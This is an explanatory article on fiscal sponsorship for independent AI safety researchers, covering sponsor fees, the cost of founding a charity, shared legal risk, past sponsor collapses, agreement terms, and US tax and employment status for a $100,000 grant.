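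Ashgro's tax filings show that demand has grown quickly. Its revenue rose from about $0.08 million in 2022 to $2.10 million in 2023 and $4.24 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' returns. Spending rose from $0.01 million to $0.53 million and then $2.67 million over the same years. About $1.16 million of the 2024 spending was outside the United States, mostly in Europe. Ashgro's largest programme, Apart Research, which organises research sprints and fellowships, spent about $520,000.

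The return also gives an idea of whether the fee covers the work. Ashgro classed $351,838 of its 2024 spending as management rather than programmes. That was 13.2% of the year's spending but 8.3% of its revenue, which is within a fee of 5% to 10%. While a sponsor is growing, it collects fees on money that its projects will spend later. If new grants slowed, Ashgro would still have to administer its existing projects, but with much less fee income. At the end of 2024 it held $2.9 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes. It had another $296,423 that it could spend freely, enough for about ten months of management costs.

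Ashgro reported five employees on its US payroll and 61 people working for it abroad, and it spent nearly as much on contract services ($0.92 million) as on salaries and benefits ($1.04 million). A project lead may become an employee, as Ashgro's *FAQs* promise, but many people on its projects are evidently contractors. Ashgro spent $2,406 on insurance, a small sum for an organisation that is legally responsible for the work of every project it houses.

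### The fee on $100,000

On a one-year grant of $100,000, a sponsor that charges 5% keeps $5,000, and one that charges 10% keeps $10,000. Rethink Priorities' starting rate of 14% would take $14,000 if it applied to the whole grant. These fees equal between 18 days and seven weeks of the researcher's funding. The remainder also has to cover the employer's share of payroll tax, any benefits and computing.

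A researcher who knows the fee rate before the award is made can ask the funder for enough to cover it. That means requesting $105,263 to have $100,000 left after a 5% fee, or $111,111 after a 10% fee. The researcher in the example already has a fixed $100,000 award and has to absorb the fee.

The cost depends on the rate and on whether the sponsor charges it on revenue, as Ashgro does, or on spending, as Convergence does. If a researcher with a $100,000 grant leaves for a job after six months with half the money unspent, a 7% fee on spending comes to about $3,500, while the same fee on revenue comes to $7,000 unless the agreement provides for a refund. A project may also pay more than one fee. If a donor gave $100,000 through Manifund to a project housed at Ashgro, and each took its full percentage, the project could end up with as little as $85,500.

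A researcher whose funder pays individuals directly doesn't need a sponsor. They can take the whole $100,000 and handle the tax and insurance alone, so a sponsor is worth its fee only if its services are worth that much to them. If the funder can pay only charities, the researcher needs a sponsor to receive the grant, and the alternative to paying the 5% or 10% fee is to found a charity.

### When a charity of one's own is cheaper

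Filing fees for a new US charity come to several hundred dollars. Most of the expense is professional help and time, first for the founding paperwork and then every year for payroll, board minutes and tax returns.

A sponsor spreads such costs over many projects. In 2024 Ashgro paid $34,487 for accounting and $25,512 for legal services, together 2.2% of its spending. At that rate, a charity that spent $100,000 a year would have about $2,200 for both. It would struggle to buy a year's bookkeeping, payroll and tax return with that, even without any legal advice.

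The costs vary too much for a single figure, but a worked example shows what they depend on. Suppose setting up takes $3,000 in fees and professional help and 60 hours more of the researcher's time than joining a sponsor would. Running the charity then takes $5,000 and 80 extra hours a year. A grant of $100,000 over a working year of 2,080 hours values the researcher's time at $48 an hour, say $50. The set-up then costs $6,000 and each year costs $9,000. Over *n* years, the average yearly cost is:

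$9,000 + $6,000 / *n*

Dividing this by the sponsor's rate gives the yearly budget at which the two options cost the same.

| Length of project | Own charity, average per year | Cheaper than a 5% sponsor above | Cheaper than a 10% sponsor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $15,000 | $300,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
| 2 years | $12,000 | $240,000 a year | $120,000 a year |
| 3 years | $11,000 | $220,000 a year | $110,000 a year |
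| 6 years | $10,000 | $200,000 a year | $100,000 a year |

On these assumptions, a sponsor would charge $5,000 to $10,000 to manage $100,000 for one year, while a new charity would cost $15,000. Even Rethink Priorities' 14% fee would be slightly cheaper than the charity. If the researcher kept winning $100,000 every year, the charity's total cost would match a 10% sponsor's after six years but would always exceed a 5% sponsor's, because the charity costs $9,000 a year to run.

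The result depends on how much money and time the founder spends on administration. A founder who spent only $2,000 and 40 hours a year on it would have running costs of $4,000 and would match the 10% sponsor in the first year. A 5% sponsor would still be cheaper for six years. For larger budgets, the table probably makes the independent charity look better than it should, because more money usually means more staff, and therefore more payroll and legal work, while Ashgro's fee can fall as a project grows. T4CI, in a guide to sponsorship, also considers a percentage fee generally cost-effective for small budgets and advises larger projects to compare the alternatives, though it gives no calculations.

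Founding a charity may take too long for the researcher, whatever it costs. IRS approval usually takes months, while Convergence promises an answer in two weeks. If a charity applies within 27 months of its founding, its exemption is normally retroactive to the founding date, but a cautious foundation may not pay until the approval letter arrives. At the end of the year, the researcher would also have to keep the charity going or dissolve it and pass any remaining assets to another charity. These burdens are minor for a team of four that expects to spend $600,000 a year for five years, and a 10% fee would be $60,000 a year, enough to pay for a good part-time administrator.

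### How much time sponsors save

If a researcher's time is worth $48 an hour, a sponsor has to save them 104 hours over the year, or two hours a week, for the time alone to be worth a $5,000 fee. For a $10,000 fee, it has to save them four hours a week. Sponsors often advertise that they save researchers time, but they have published little evidence of how much.

The most useful evidence comes from BERI's January 2022 survey of its university collaborators. BERI wrote to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 collaborations, and favoured those it had helped recently. Twenty-eight replied, anonymously. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. Twenty-three people also estimated the share of projects that BERI had made slower or harder;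 22 said none and one said 20%.

As BERI pointed out, these averages treat every collaborator as having the same number of projects. A professor whose only project depended on BERI counts as much as a research centre with twenty projects that didn't. Non-response could matter more, because the 35% would fall to 17% if the 30 people who did not reply had no projects that depended on BERI. Anonymity meant that respondents had no need to be polite, but they were still judging a free service that most of them presumably wanted to keep. It is also hard for anyone to know whether a project would have happened without BERI.

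Even if the answers are accurate, they come from people in a different position from an independent researcher. BERI's collaborators had a university to employ them and receive their grants, but they lacked a quick way to buy things and hire people. One respondent praised BERI's help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". An independent researcher has no university purchasing office to get around and can rent a processor in minutes with a credit card, which suggests a smaller benefit. But if the only willing funder gives money only to charities, the project cannot start without a sponsor, and the benefit is larger than anything a university group would report. The survey cannot show which effect is stronger, since BERI asked no independent researchers and its respondents were not paying 5% or 10% for the help.

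One complaint in the survey is relevant to independent researchers. A respondent who had left an organisation no longer qualified for BERI's operational support and had to move the work to another provider. The support was tied to the institution, so the researcher lost it along with the institution's other services.

Later evidence consists mostly of activity counts and testimonials. Rethink Priorities' figures to the end of 2025 include 16 completed hiring rounds and 32 successful visa applications, but they don't measure how much time this work saved clients. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch, credited the Rethink Priorities team with freeing "hundreds of hours" that Epoch would otherwise have spent on operations. That would cover a 10% fee on a $100,000 grant, but Epoch was hiring staff, and its budget and fee were presumably much larger. On Ashgro's home page,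 the coordinator of AI Safety Info, an online guide to the subject, thanks Ashgro for working out how to pay a global team.

A lone researcher doesn't hire staff or pay people in several countries, two tasks that take a great deal of time. With one salary, one grant and a few invoices a month, the researcher may have less than four hours of paperwork a week for a sponsor to take over. No sponsor appears to have surveyed its one-person projects to measure this.

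## Loss of control and the failure of sponsors

A researcher who joins a sponsor gives up some control over the work, in addition to paying the fee. The researcher also depends on a charity that may run out of money, and that may house dozens of other projects, any of which can get it into trouble.

### Sharing a legal body

Elizabeth (2023), in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, argued that sponsorship makes projects too cautious. Under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), the sponsor and its projects are one legal entity, so anyone who sues over one project sues the entity that holds every project's money. The projects' reputations also affect one another, because outsiders are reasonably sceptical when projects with the same sponsor call themselves independent. A risk can therefore be worth taking for one project but not for the sponsor as a whole.

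Suppose a frank blog post is worth $5,000 to a project and carries a 1% chance of a legal dispute that would cost each affected project $200,000. A project on its own faces an expected cost of $2,000 and should publish. If ten projects share the legal body, the expected cost is $20,000, and a sponsor that cares about all of them will refuse to allow it. Elizabeth expected this problem to reduce candid public information, because the benefits of such information are often intangible.

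Asking permission takes time even when the answer is yes, because somebody has to consult everyone who shares the risk. Elizabeth compared this to six housemates negotiating safety rules during the covid pandemic. There may be a version of the plan that everyone would accept, but nobody finds it because the talks are too tedious.

Most of Elizabeth's examples came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States. By November 2022, according to Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, they housed about a dozen projects, including EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and three independent researchers. FTX, whose foundation had given them money, collapsed that month. For the rest of the year, staff and board members needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. The philosopher William MacAskill, who sat on the British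 board, tried many times to publish something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against letting him.

The board also stopped a pledge drive at Giving What We Can, a project that asks people to promise part of their income to charity. Its director explained that the board had set a conservative rule and had no time to review exceptions. Elizabeth thought the decision was reasonable but expected its causes (risk to sister projects and overworked boards) to recur.

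In another case, the leader of a sponsored project wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue, and someone at Effective Ventures refused to allow it. When Elizabeth sent the leader this account to check, the leader was no longer sure that publishing would have been wise, or that Effective Ventures was to blame. The leader considered writing a fuller version under their own name but would have had to consult colleagues first, so Elizabeth dropped the idea and described the failed attempt instead.

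Zach Robinson, who became head of the American charity in January 2023, largely confirms the mechanism. Robinson writes that only some projects wanted to talk about FTX, but all of them would have borne the legal risk. Even then, Robinson and colleagues were fairly confident that the policy was too strict, and when they pressed their lawyers, they often found the advice overly broad. They relaxed the policy considerably in February 2023, but some staff stayed silent out of fear or confusion. Robinson remains very unsure whether adopting it was a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits. In late 2023 the boards decided to spin all the projects out into separate organisations, partly to stop them sharing risks and, in any case, most of the projects wanted to leave.

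### Replies to the argument

Ozzie Gooen runs QURI, a small research group that was independent before it joined Rethink Priorities. Gooen had not wanted to hire someone for operations. Rethink Priorities supplied an experienced team and would replace QURI's contact person if that person left. It also took enough responsibility for QURI's finances that Gooen expected it to object to anything "sketchy", or to throw QURI out. Gooen called this a "floor" for operations and basic policies, though not much help with strategy. According to *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*, QURI had spent months while independent on questions such as which accountants to hire.

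Gooen had seen nothing at Rethink Priorities like the trouble at Effective Ventures. This didn't reassure Elizabeth, because Effective Ventures had also been a rubber stamp until the crisis, when it was too late to fix. Elizabeth added that "fiscal sponsorship" in the post meant sharing a legal structure without oversight. But a US sponsor that provides no oversight is neglecting its legal duty of control, so some version of the minimum oversight Gooen described is compulsory.

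An anonymous commenter defended the restraint, arguing that MacAskill could have influenced witnesses if he had published before the investigation ended, and that a board may be helping people when it stops them from posting angry comments. This is a fair point about some of the examples, but the same review can also delay a project's harmless posts. Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on sponsorship at Rethink Priorities, replied that much depends on the legal form. Under Model L, the project is housed in its own company, and most of the liabilities stay with that company.

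Elizabeth's post also appeared on LessWrong, where one reader urged people to form companies instead, and another estimated that charitable status takes about four extra hours of work and a wait of several months. But funders that pay only charities would not pay a company, and the four-hour estimate excludes the yearly work of running a charity.

### The argument for one person

Elizabeth guessed that several large organisations should not share a legal entity, but that sponsorship would still make sense for short projects. That would include a researcher with a one-year grant, who is unlikely to endanger anyone else's work and has to persuade one office rather than a dozen project leaders.

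The researcher can still be harmed by other people's risks. If a sponsor houses 30 projects and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a serious legal dispute, the chance of at least one dispute in a year is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). The 1% is illustrative, and most disputes would probably be minor. But the three independent researchers at Effective Ventures shared a legal entity with projects that had taken FTX's money, whether or not they had taken any themselves. In 2022 some of those projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet sent, which in effect used up Effective Ventures' uncommitted funds. Effective Ventures also began keeping a list of people whose donations it would refuse on behalf of every project.

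A researcher who wants the final say on publication generally has to accept more of the liability. Suppose experiments show that a simple trick makes a company's AI model give dangerous instructions, and the company's lawyers object to publication. Under Model A, the sponsor could be sued, so it will want to decide whether to publish. Under grant-based sponsorship (Model C), the researcher is legally separate from the sponsor and can publish independently, but would face a lawsuit largely alone.

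### Orderly closures

A sponsor can close its programme even if it is not failing. Rethink Charity ended its sponsorship programme in 2022 because it thought other sponsors could provide services at least as good for a comparable price.

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, offered researchers coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship. When its head, JJ Hepworth, paused its main work indefinitely, the legal entity stayed open and continued to sponsor other people's projects. Hepworth was burnt out, and the charity had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund was itself short of money, and a donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, taking the fund's silence as a sign that it had doubts about the charity. Hepworth later started Ashgro. Sponsors in this field often rely on the same few funders as the researchers they house,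 so a researcher could lose a sponsor and a grant renewal in the same year.

The best-documented closure is Open Collective Foundation's, a US charity that sponsored more than 600 groups. The charity had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to match, according to *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024* (Strode, 2024). It told the groups by email that its business model could not support the services it offered and the fees it paid for its technology platform. It announced the closure on 28 February 2024, and groups could not receive money after 15 March, 16 days later. They could not have employees after 30 June and had to spend or transfer everything by 30 September.

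*Dissolution Update For Collectives* (Strode, 2024) assured the groups that their balances were accurate and insured. But a group could move its balance only to another 501(c)(3) charity, and only after Open Collective Foundation had checked that charity. Open Collective Foundation's *Dissolution FAQ* warned that if a group failed to spend or move its money in time, the group would lose it to another sponsor, to support that sponsor's legal or financial compliance. When the programme ended, *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) acknowledged that many groups had had to stop operating, though many others had found new sponsors or founded charities.

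In May 2025 the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy founded in 1997, announced that it was out of money and would lay off most of its staff, move the organisations it sponsored to other sponsors and wind down by the end of September, which gave them about four and a half months' notice (Meridian Institute, 2025). Its projects included the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members had backed the fund, took over its management directly (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). The fund had a wealthy parent organisation ready to take it back, which a lone researcher would not have.

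### When the sponsor has spent the money

The San Francisco Parks Alliance held money for about 80 community groups. In spring 2025 its leaders admitted using at least $3.8 million in restricted funds to cover operating costs. One group, Sutro Stewards, restored habitat with a staff of eight who were legally employees of the Parks Alliance. KQED's *SF Parks Alliance to Shut Down Amid Misspending Scandal* reports that the staff learned by email on a Monday that their jobs had ended the previous Friday. The Parks Alliance still held about $175,000 that Sutro Stewards had raised. According to KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions*, groups had begun to complain about slow reimbursements in late April, roughly five weeks before the collapse.

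In Philadelphia, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers froze payments to its projects in late summer 2025 and closed its sponsorship programme in December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* (2026), an outside review found that the federation had lost more than $426,000 belonging to 24 projects. It had let projects with no money write cheques against other projects' balances, without recording whose money went to whom. Of 104 projects, 34 found a new sponsor or became independent, 39 closed or were already defunct, and 31 were still looking or may have had contracts that tied them to the federation. The leaders of the affected groups put the damage at $719,812 across 62 organisations, according to WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'*.

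In an older case, the International Humanities Center, a California sponsor, stopped answering its projects' calls in the winter of 2011–12, and its website went down. The projects were left with confusing and inconsistent explanations of what had happened to their money. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vanishing Act* calls the story "murky." More than 200 groups had money tied up there, and Texas Public Radio (2012) reported losses from $6,000 for a bluebird club to $400,000 for an Afghan women's charity.

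None of these three sponsors worked in AI safety, and WHYY describes such failures as infrequent. But two of the three had problems with growth or disorder that could easily arise at an AI safety sponsor. The federation's head said it took on clients too quickly without proper financial controls, and Open Collective Foundation gave a similar explanation. Robinson describes the same problem at Effective Ventures before 2022.

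If the sponsor runs out of money, a researcher employed under Model A cannot claim the unspent grant balance as a debt, because the grant belonged to the sponsor. However, Third Bit's *Lessons from Business* (2026) notes that employees who are owed wages are creditors, whom a closing organisation must notify, usually with a set period for claims before it distributes what is left. Under Model C, a researcher with a signed grant agreement may have a claim to promised instalments, depending on the agreement's wording, but would still have to collect them from an insolvent charity.

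### When the sponsor loses its exemption

A sponsor can also lose its tax exemption while it still has money. Ezel's *Charity status revoked over uncontrolled sponsorships and noncharitable activity* reproduces a decision the IRS released in 2017 about a charity that sponsored many projects. The charity could not show that it controlled the projects' money or that the projects had spent it charitably. On its lawyer's advice, its staff refused to answer questions about its largest project, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. The case was extreme, since the IRS also found political activity and unexplained payments, and the decision sets no precedent.

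After revocation, a charity can stay open and pay salaries as long as it has money. But donors can no longer deduct gifts to it, and private foundations have to treat it as a non-charity, which means extra paperwork. The charity, which also holds the projects' money, must file tax returns going back to the date the revocation took effect and pay any tax due. A sponsored researcher who had done nothing wrong would need to move to another charity before the next grant payment. The dispute over this charity lasted more than two years, but the IRS does not normally announce an examination, so the projects may have known only what their sponsor chose to tell them.

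### Terms to agree in advance

The Bush Foundation, an American grantmaker, requires every sponsorship agreement it sees to include termination provisions. Its *Fiscal sponsorship information* also recommends terms on how the sponsor holds and tracks the money, who owns intellectual property and what happens if the sponsored organisation dissolves. It does not mention that the sponsor might dissolve, so researchers should raise that themselves.

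The most useful term is probably a right to leave at any time, on perhaps 60 days' notice, with the unspent balance going to another charity. A sponsor can promise to transfer the balance by a fixed date to any public charity that passes ordinary checks, but it can't promise to pay whomever the researcher names, since that would give up its control of the money. In Philadelphia, a cooking programme for teenagers that left the federation in January 2025, well before the freeze, did not get its money until May. The agreement should also bar the sponsor from attaching conditions to the exit. Projects that wanted relief from the federation had to sign papers that included a promise not to disparage it.

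Separate accounting means the sponsor keeps a distinct ledger for the project and sends a statement every month. This would not have stopped the Parks Alliance, whose funds were restricted on paper, but it can give an early warning. The Philadelphia cooking programme once asked for financial records and received two mismatched versions ten minutes apart. Before signing, a researcher can also use the sponsor's latest tax return or audit to compare its cash and pledges with the money donors have restricted. If the restricted sum is larger, the sponsor may already be spending its projects' money.

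Notice of closure should give the end dates of both the job and the funding, because they may differ. A sponsor can promise 90 days' notice, but it can keep that promise only if it has enough reserves to pay staff for that long.

Ownership is harder to fix later than any other term, since intellectual property does not pass automatically to anyone when an organisation dissolves. Third Bit advises explicitly listing everything in a handover, which for an AI researcher would mean code, data, drafts, domain names and accounts. An open-source licence gives some protection without negotiation because, as Third Bit's *Governance, Assets, and State* points out, such licences are irrevocable. Once a sponsor has released code under one, the researcher can keep using it whoever owns it. This doesn't work for results too dangerous to release, such as a reliable method for breaking a model's safeguards.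 The agreement should assign those to the researcher or a named successor.

The last term is freedom to publish. A sponsor has to control the researcher's spending but doesn't need to control the conclusions. A workable compromise lets the sponsor delay a paper for, say, 30 days to take legal advice, after which the researcher may publish without the sponsor's name. The agreement should say that this still applies during a crisis, because that is when Effective Ventures imposed its restrictions. Some sponsors' lawyers would reject this term, so a researcher whose topic is likely to anger a company should find out whether the sponsor will accept it before joining.

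### Six months left

Suppose the researcher is employed under Model A and is halfway through the year. Ignoring fees, $50,000 of the $100,000 is still in the sponsor's account.

If the sponsor closes on Open Collective Foundation's timetable, the researcher stays on the payroll for four months and uses about $33,300. The job then ends with $16,700 unspent and three months left to move it. Few sponsors would want a project with two months of funding left, and Convergence Analysis's minimum of $100,000 a year would probably exclude it. The researcher would do better to start looking for a new sponsor on the day of the announcement, while there is still $50,000 to offer. Failing that, the researcher can bring forward the remaining experiments and spend the balance on computing before the deadline.

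If the sponsor fails as the Parks Alliance did, the researcher's job is already over when the email arrives. The whole $50,000 may also be gone, which would make a right to transfer the balance worthless. The funder can limit the loss by paying in installments. With four quarterly payments of $25,000, the sponsor holds at most $25,000 just after the third payment arrives, and the funder can send the fourth through another charity. If the sponsor fails just before the third payment, it holds almost nothing. The researcher can ask for this schedule when the funder drafts the grant agreement, and it requires little of the funder beyond three more transfers.

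If the sponsor forbids public statements because of another project's lawsuit, the researcher keeps the job and the money, but the paper may not appear before the year ends. The 30-day term still leaves the researcher five months to publish. Without it, the researcher could leave when the grant runs out with no paper to show the next funder and, as a former employee, no clear right to publish the draft.

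Even a researcher who leaves a weak sponsor early enough may have to wait for the money. A delay from January to May, like the cooking programme's, would hold up about $33,000 of pay and research costs at $8,333 a month. The researcher would have to cover those from savings or do without.

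## Pay, tax and employment status

A researcher can receive $100,000 as a grantee, a contractor or an employee. The choice affects who deals with the tax office and what the researcher can claim if the work stops. It affects the amount of tax owed less than many grantees expect.

### Four ways to be paid

In the simplest arrangement, a funder sends a grant straight to the researcher's bank account. If the researcher is a US citizen or resident, the funder withholds no tax and may not send a tax form. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropologists, does not give its US grantees a Form 1099, which payers use to report many payments other than wages. It does warn them that they may owe tax. Because no tax is withheld, the researcher usually has to make estimated payments to the IRS every quarter.

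A contractor's fee is payment for a piece of work. Sponsors that use Model B pay researchers this way. The payer withholds no tax but normally reports the fee on a Form 1099. The researcher then calculates profit on Schedule C of the tax return and self-employment tax on Schedule SE.

Under Model A, the sponsor pays the researcher a salary. It withholds income tax and the employee's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes, adds the employer's half, and reports the year's pay and withholding on a Form W-2. The researcher still files a return, but the sponsor has already sent in most of the tax. Employees also get a minimum wage, compensation for injuries at work and usually unemployment insurance, though many states exempt charities with fewer than four employees from unemployment coverage.

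If the researcher lives in a country where the sponsor has no office, the sponsor can pay an employer of record to employ the researcher there.

| Route | Who withholds tax | What the researcher files | Employee rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to the person | Nobody, for US citizens and residents | Return and quarterly payments | None |
| Contractor's fee | Nobody, for US citizens and residents | Return with business schedules, and quarterly payments | None |
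| Salary from a Model A sponsor | The sponsor | Ordinary return | Those of US law, plus the sponsor's benefits |
| Salary through an employer of record | The employer of record | Whatever the country asks of employees | Those of local law, often including paid leave and notice |

When a sponsor pays a researcher a salary, part of the grant has to stay in reserve so that the sponsor can be sure of meeting the payroll. NOPI and Raft are both general sponsors. NOPI, which is based in the US, requires each project to budget for at least twice its monthly employment costs. Raft wants two months' payroll in the account at all times, and four months' before it hires anyone. If a grant covers exactly one year of employment at $92,000, two months' costs are $15,333, and the balance falls below that in the eleventh month. A researcher with one grant and no renewal should ask in advance whether the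 sponsor would then end the job early.

### The $100,000 in the United States

Self-employed people in the United States pay Social Security and Medicare taxes as a single self-employment tax. The rate is 15.3%, with 12.4% for Social Security and 2.9% for Medicare, according to the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*. The tax applies to 92.35% of profit, as Credit Karma's worked example shows. The other 7.65% is excluded to match the treatment of employees, whose taxable wages leave out the employer's half of the tax.

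On a $100,000 grant with no expenses, the calculation is:

$100,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153 = $14,130

The Social Security part of the tax applies only up to an annual limit. The researcher pays it on the whole amount, which is below the 2026 limit of $184,500. The limit rises to $192,300 in 2027, with the tax rates unchanged, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026).

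An employee and their employer each pay 6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025). If a sponsor takes an 8% fee from $100,000, the remaining $92,000 has to cover both the salary and the employer's 7.65% on top of it. The salary is therefore $92,000 / 1.0765, or about $85,460.

| | Self-employed | Employee, no fee | Employee, 8% fee |
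|---|---|---|---|
| Award | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $7,106 | $6,538 |
| Salary | None | $92,894 | $85,462 |
| Tax the researcher pays | $14,130 | $7,106 | $6,538 |
| Left before income tax | $85,870 | $85,788 | $78,924 |

Without the sponsor's fee, the employee and the self-employed researcher end up with amounts that differ by about $80. With the $8,000 fee, the employee has $6,946 less, which is the real cost of the sponsor's services. The difference is smaller than the fee because the money that goes to the sponsor isn't subject to payroll tax.

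Steven Byrnes seems to contradict this in the comments on Wagner's post, where he reported that a given sum of grant income was "considerably worse" for him than the same sum in salary. Both claims are right. An employer that offers a $100,000 salary pays another $7,650 in payroll tax on top of it, while a researcher with a fixed award has to pay both halves of that tax out of the award on either route.

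Computing costs don't change the comparison much. A self-employed researcher who spends $15,000 on processors pays self-employment tax only on the remaining $85,000, which lowers the tax to $12,010. A Model A sponsor pays the same bill from the project's fund before setting the salary.

For income tax, a self-employed researcher can deduct half of the self-employment tax, and often up to 20% of business income under a separate rule that doesn't apply to employees. Byrnes found that this second deduction helped, but not enough to make up for the missing employer contribution. Employees have an advantage on benefits, because the health premiums an employer pays are exempt from payroll tax, while a self-employed person pays self-employment tax on the money used to buy insurance.

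The timing of grants can also raise a researcher's tax bill. Byrnes once received 26 months of pay in one calendar year, which would have pushed him into much higher income tax brackets if it had been taxed as it arrived. He used accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it, and called the result "perfectly lovely". Anyone who expects two grants in one year may benefit from talking to an accountant before the second one arrives.

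### Whether a grant is self-employment income

The researcher owes the $14,130 only if the grant counts as self-employment income, which they may be able to dispute. If the grant is a fellowship, it is subject to income tax but not self-employment tax. The IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* generally defines a fellowship grant as money that helps an individual "in the pursuit of study or research". Many AI safety grants fit that description. Only students pursuing a degree can exclude any of a fellowship grant from their taxable income.

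The main precedent is the case of Marc Spiegelman, a geologist who began a one-year, $27,500 fellowship at Columbia University in 1989 to study how magma rises through the earth. Spiegelman chose the subject, kept no office hours and reported to no supervisor, and Columbia had no right to the results. But Columbia reported the money as "nonemployee compensation", and the IRS demanded $1,790 in tax for the first half-year. The Tax Court held that the fellowship was not subject to self-employment tax because the money came from the university's generosity and not from a business, regardless of how Columbia had reported it. Tax Notes' *Tax Court Holds Taxable Fellowship Grant Not Subject to Self-Employment Tax* (1994) reprints the full opinion.

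Whether a researcher owes self-employment tax depends mainly on whether the funder gets something in return. Freedom to choose the work is not enough by itself to avoid the tax. The court discussed a 1957 IRS ruling on a researcher who worked free of the host institution's control, on a salary from a government foundation that kept rights in any patents. The IRS decided that the foundation was paying for services and that the researcher owed self-employment tax as an independent contractor. But in a 1960 ruling, the IRS said that a true fellowship can never be business income, and the court endorsed that view.

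AI safety funders choose projects in the hope that the research will make AI safer. Under the reasoning of a 1954 case about a Guggenheim fellow, that hope does not turn a grant into a fee. The IRS had made a similar argument in that case, suggesting that the foundation adopted its fellows' projects as its own. The court disagreed, finding that the foundation made gifts to capable people so that they could carry out their own projects.

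An experienced researcher has a weaker case than Spiegelman. The court found that Spiegelman, who had only recently been a doctoral student, worked mainly to further his own education and training. A researcher in their fifth year of funding renewals looks more like someone earning a living.

The Tax Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Wang v. Commissioner* (2014), summarised in the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Stipend of Doctoral Student Includible in Income and Subject to Self-Employment Tax*. A doctoral student did medical research for a company owned by the student's father, and the company paid for the work out of a government grant. The court held that the student was the company's contractor and owed self-employment tax on the full payment. The case is easy to distinguish from a lone researcher's because the company needed someone to do its research.

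Institutions and advisers don't all treat stipends and grants the same way for tax. MIT (2022) tells its postdoctoral fellows that their stipends are generally not subject to Social Security or Medicare tax. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that participants should regard its stipends as private grants for independent research and a seminar programme. Byrnes files as self-employed. EA Funds says in *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income, apparently with grantees who filed as self-employed in mind.

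In *Tax reporting for fellowship awards*, the tax lawyer Block advises science writers to report a fellowship as "other income" and keep it off Schedule C, which saves $1,413 on a $10,000 award. Block warns that some paid tax preparers don't know this. The same article describes deducting the fellowship's expenses on Schedule C, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fellowship isn't business income. For someone with a $15,000 computing bill, losing that deduction would cost $3,300 at a 22% income tax rate, a sizeable part of the saving.

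A year without self-employment tax adds nothing to the researcher's Social Security record, because the government uses Schedule SE to work out benefits. The IRS may also decide that the researcher owed the tax. George Washington University offers postdocs on one federal training grant a template letter in case the IRS asks why they didn't pay it. In Spiegelman's case, the IRS first added a 20% penalty and later dropped it. A 20% penalty on $14,130 of unpaid tax would be $2,826, plus interest.

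The researcher's status under the one-year grant depends a good deal on the wording of the agreement. If the agreement supports the researcher's own study of a topic, gives the funder no rights in the results and requires only a report on the year, there is a reasonable argument that the grant is a fellowship. If it pays for a specified set of tests that the funder will own and use, the researcher is a contractor. Many agreements fall between these two, and a cautious researcher would keep the $14,130 in a savings account until a tax adviser has read the agreement.

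### Contractors who are really employees

Misclassification means treating a worker as a contractor when they are legally an employee. The payer avoids withholding, its half of payroll tax and the cost of benefits. In the United States, a worker's status for tax purposes depends mainly on who has the right to control how the work is done. It also depends on who bears the financial risk and how permanent the relationship is. Signing a contract as an "independent contractor" does not settle the matter.

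Employment status is unusually difficult for fiscal sponsors because charity law obliges them to control the project's money. A sponsor can meet that duty by approving a budget and checking receipts, which leaves the researcher free to decide how to run the experiments. If it also sets working hours, supplies the laptop and pays the same sum every month with no end date, the researcher is probably an employee. NOPI requires both contractors and employees to accept its confidentiality and non-solicitation agreements. Such terms are common in contracts between businesses, but they would be slight evidence of control.

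Calling someone a fellow does not stop the IRS from treating their stipend as wages. The accounting firm EY (2017) reported that the IRS had withdrawn a favourable 2005 ruling that one institution had relied on for twelve years when paying stipends to certain research fellows. The IRS now considered the stipends payment for services, and therefore wages subject to withholding. The change applied only to that institution's future payments.

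If a sponsor pays a researcher $92,000 as a contractor and the IRS later decides that the researcher was an employee, the sponsor owes $7,038 for the employer's half of payroll tax. It may also owe penalties and some of the income tax it failed to withhold. The sponsor's agreement with the project may let it take these amounts from the project's fund. The researcher will also have gone without unemployment insurance and any benefits the sponsor gives its staff.

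A worker can ask the IRS to decide whether they are an employee or a contractor by filing Form SS-8. Filing is free, but the IRS will contact the payer, which most workers would probably not want midway through a project that the payer hosts. A direct grant carries much less risk of misclassification because the funder normally gives no instructions about the work.

### US withholding on grants that go abroad

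A US funder that pays a foreigner who lives abroad has to decide whether to withhold US tax. The standard rate is 30% of the gross payment, with no deduction for expenses. Funders are careful because, according to a draft IRS guide for 2026, the payer is personally liable for tax it should have withheld. If a payer can't yet tell how much of a payment is taxable, it may hold 30% in escrow for up to a year.

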